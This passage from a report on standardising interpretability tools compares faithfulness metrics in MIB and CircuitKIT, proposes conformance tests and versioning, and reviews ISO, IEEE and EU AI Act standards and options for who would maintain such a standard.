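MIB already specifies much of a protocol for evaluating circuits, including the corrupted prompts, the metrics and a private part of the test data. CircuitKIT is more flexible, but its faithfulness scores aren't always comparable with MIB's. MIB uses the model with every component ablated as the zero point of the scale, whereas CircuitKIT uses the full model on the corrupted prompt.

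The two zero points should agree if the ablation patches in activations from the corrupted prompt, but they can differ under mean ablation. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt, 0 with every component set to its mean activation, and 2 for the circuit. CircuitKIT's formula gives (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, and MIB's gives (2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.5.

Both formulas also give unreliable results when the two reference values are almost equal. If the full model scores 0.51 on the clean prompt and 0.50 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 1.5 gets a faithfulness of 100. CircuitKIT marks such results as invalid, which is a sensible rule for a standard to adopt.

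A good score means little without a control, because a large random circuit can also do well. CircuitKIT compares each circuit with random circuits of the same size:

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of random scores

If the circuit scores 3 and the random circuits average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 4. A protocol would have to set a minimum number of random circuits, because three or four give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

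The standard would also have to require different prompts for finding a circuit and for testing it, and specify how many seeds to run. CircuitKIT repeats the search on different samples and measures how much the circuits overlap and how similarly they rank the components. Publishing the result of every run, along with the average and spread, would let readers judge whether a small difference between two methods is real.

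For token scores, the protocol should also require researchers to publish any replacement text they used.

### Conformance tests and versions

A conformance test can be very small. The ones below use examples and bugs from earlier sections.

| Test | Correct result | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients for x² from 0 to 1, with five right endpoints | 1.2 | The library uses a different integration rule from the one it reports |
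| Add a vector to a layer's output for two texts at once | The activations of both texts change | The code changes only the first text, as happened after Transformers 4.54 |
| Compare attention outputs with Hugging Face's on a text of several tokens | They match to within rounding error | The library rotates the wrong numbers in queries and keys, as happened with ERNIE 4.5 |
| Set a normalised value to zero in a model with β = 1, W = 3 and b = 0 | 0 with raw weights, 3 with folded weights | The library reports the wrong weight processing |

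Each test needs an error tolerance, which should depend on the number format. Names and shapes are easier to test. TransformerLens can build a model without loading its weights, so developers could check the shapes for a very large model with few computing resources.

The standard would also need version numbers. Adding an optional field could raise the version from 1.0 to 1.1, while any change to the meaning of an existing field would require version 2.0. This matters for tools such as NeuronScope, whose planned move to TransformerBridge could change its head scores without changing its format version.

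Clear rules for old hook names would also help. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, old names keep working on the bridge without changes, but TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists names such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` only for compatibility mode. A test that requests each old name would show users which ones work by default.

A standard would also have to define "supported". Dumas counts 16 architecture families supported by nnterp in one part of his paper and 21 in another. Under a standard, a library could claim support only for models that have passed the tests, and would publish a list of those models.

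### How much to standardise

A common API would let researchers write an experiment once and run it on many models. Dumas argues this for nnterp and adds that shared code makes studies easier to replicate. Wang and colleagues want something similar for cloud services and describe their interface in OpenAPI 3.0, a standard format for documenting web APIs.

However, a shared API doesn't make the explanations right. Wang and colleagues tested their design on image classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They couldn't see inside these models, so they took the explanations from ResNet, an open model. They then hid the parts of each image that the explanation marked as unimportant. With one method, EigenCAM, this changed the service's prediction by more than half for 64.7% of the data, although the API worked. A single API would also force libraries with different styles to share one design,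 even though Pyvene's lists and NNsight's tracing suit different experiments.

A common file format would let libraries keep their own APIs. If five libraries produce explanations and four tools evaluate them, direct conversion takes up to 20 converters, but a common format takes nine. Seth and colleagues already use this approach within CircuitKIT. IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, once planned something similar. Its *Standard for XAI* (2021), the authorisation for a project called P2976, includes among the project's purposes moving AI systems from one implementation to another with the help of an XML Schema (a formal description of a file's structure). The main objection is that two valid files can still mean different things, as with the two meanings of "neuron" in CircuitScores. A file format only works if the standard also defines the operations.

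A shared benchmark evaluates results, so developers can write their code however they like. Some researchers might therefore want benchmarks to be the only standard, although Mueller and colleagues, who built the MIB benchmark, don't argue against other kinds. Benchmarks don't help someone explain her own model on her own data, because she still has to choose an ablation and a metric.

Another option is to put stable hook points inside Hugging Face Transformers, which most of these libraries rely on. One fix there could have prevented the silent bugs after version 4.54 in every library. Dumas' account of those bugs is the best argument for such hooks, although he doesn't propose them and is instead exploring closer integration between nnterp and NNsight. There appears to be no formal proposal. Hugging Face's developers would have to maintain the hooks for a small share of their users, and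 fast attention code would still not store the full table of attention weights. Stable hooks also wouldn't settle questions such as how to aggregate scores.

The last position is to wait, because methods and architectures are still changing. Nobody named here argues for this outright, but there is good evidence for it. Dumas accepts that different names partly reflect real differences between architectures. A standard written in 2022 would probably have assumed one residual stream and an attention block in every layer, and those assumptions don't fit AltUp or hybrid models. CircuitScores still has no way to represent learned features.

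The argument that standardising too early would hold back new methods is strong for detailed names and a common API, but much weaker for a result record. Recording the baseline or the software version doesn't stop anyone from inventing a new method, and the format can add fields later. Waiting also does harm, because results published without these settings are hard to reproduce. The best first step is probably a small result record with a few conformance tests, which would leave each library's API unchanged.

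### ISO, IEEE and the EU AI Act

Formal standards for explainable AI already exist, but they mostly define terms and give general guidance.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Does it set a file format, metric or test? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in September 2025 | No, it describes methods and gives guidance |
| IEEE 2894 | Active since 2024 | It covers evaluation, but as a guide |
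| IEEE P2976 | In development | It plans requirements for calling a system explainable |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, it sets duties for providers |
| prEN 18229-3 | European draft | It plans requirements for transparency and human oversight |

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines terms, sorts explanation methods by their properties and discusses which ones suit developers, users, auditors and regulators. It has sections on ablation and on evaluating explanations, but none on a file format or conformance tests.

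The vocabulary of a March 2025 ISO/IEC draft doesn't quite match that of interpretability research. The draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect match the system's decisions. This differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model's actual reasons. If a model rejects loan applications because of the applicant's postcode, an explanation based on income would give the wrong reason, but it could still predict every decision correctly if income and postcode are closely enough correlated.

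IEEE 2894 is a guide to building and evaluating explainable systems. Its listed contents include definitions, types of method, the uses that suit each type, and performance evaluation (IEEE, 2024). The summary on StandICT.eu's page, *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mentions "measurable solutions" for accuracy, privacy and security. The guide may therefore suggest metrics, but it wouldn't require them, because IEEE guides are advisory.

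P2976 could go further, since its working group wants to set mandatory requirements for calling a system partly or fully explainable. But the group expected to finish by July 2024, and IEEE had to renew the project's authorisation in November 2025. The new scope, in IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), no longer mentions the XML Schema. The group may still produce one, but no formal project has yet publicly committed to a file format for explanations.

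The EU AI Act is legally binding. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider might meet this duty without using an attribution library. The article applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

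CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) identifies the law's broad scope as a central difficulty. One article has to cover many kinds of models and uses, so detailed rules must come from elsewhere.

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to supply such rules. According to its *General FAQ*, the request includes transparency, human oversight and logging. A company that follows the resulting standards can gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its system meets the matching legal requirement unless they find otherwise.

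An early draft covered transparency, human oversight and logging together, but logging now has its own document. Transparency and human oversight are in prEN 18229-3, which will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, according to a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3*, 2026). Logging is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the European logging draft had gone out for comment and that a related international standard had reached its final draft. Logs record what a system does while it runs, so a result record could be stored with them, but a log entry doesn't define how to calculate an explanation.

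### Who would maintain it

A formal standards body could give a standard legal weight, but it would be slow. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254* dates the start of the project to February 2021, more than four and a half years before publication. In that time, TransformerLens was created and reached its third major version. The published document costs 204 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025), which is a small sum for a company but would discourage volunteers who maintain free software.

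Speeding up a formal process can narrow the group of people who write the standard. To have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts already on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the decision exceptional and says it balances speed with inclusiveness. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had already questioned the committee's transparency and range of expertise.

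The maintainers of the main libraries could work faster by keeping the definitions and tests in a public repository. They know which errors occur in practice, and they would have to implement the standard anyway. The risk is that the largest library's conventions become the rules. One safeguard would be to adopt a rule only after two libraries with separate code have passed its tests. For attribution methods, Captum and Interpreto would meet this requirement, but Captum and Inseq would not, because Inseq calls Captum's code.

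The definitions also need a licence that lets anyone implement them. CircuitKIT's licence forbids commercial use, so its developers would have to release the CircuitScores format separately before companies could safely adopt it.

Running the tests would need little compute, because most errors show up on small models such as GPT-2 small. Most of the work would be reviewing changes, answering questions and updating the tests after each release of Transformers. Volunteers already struggle to do this for single libraries, as the change of maintainer at TransformerLens showed. Research funders could pay for a part-time maintainer, or the companies that use these libraries could share the cost, but no organisation appears to have offered to do either.
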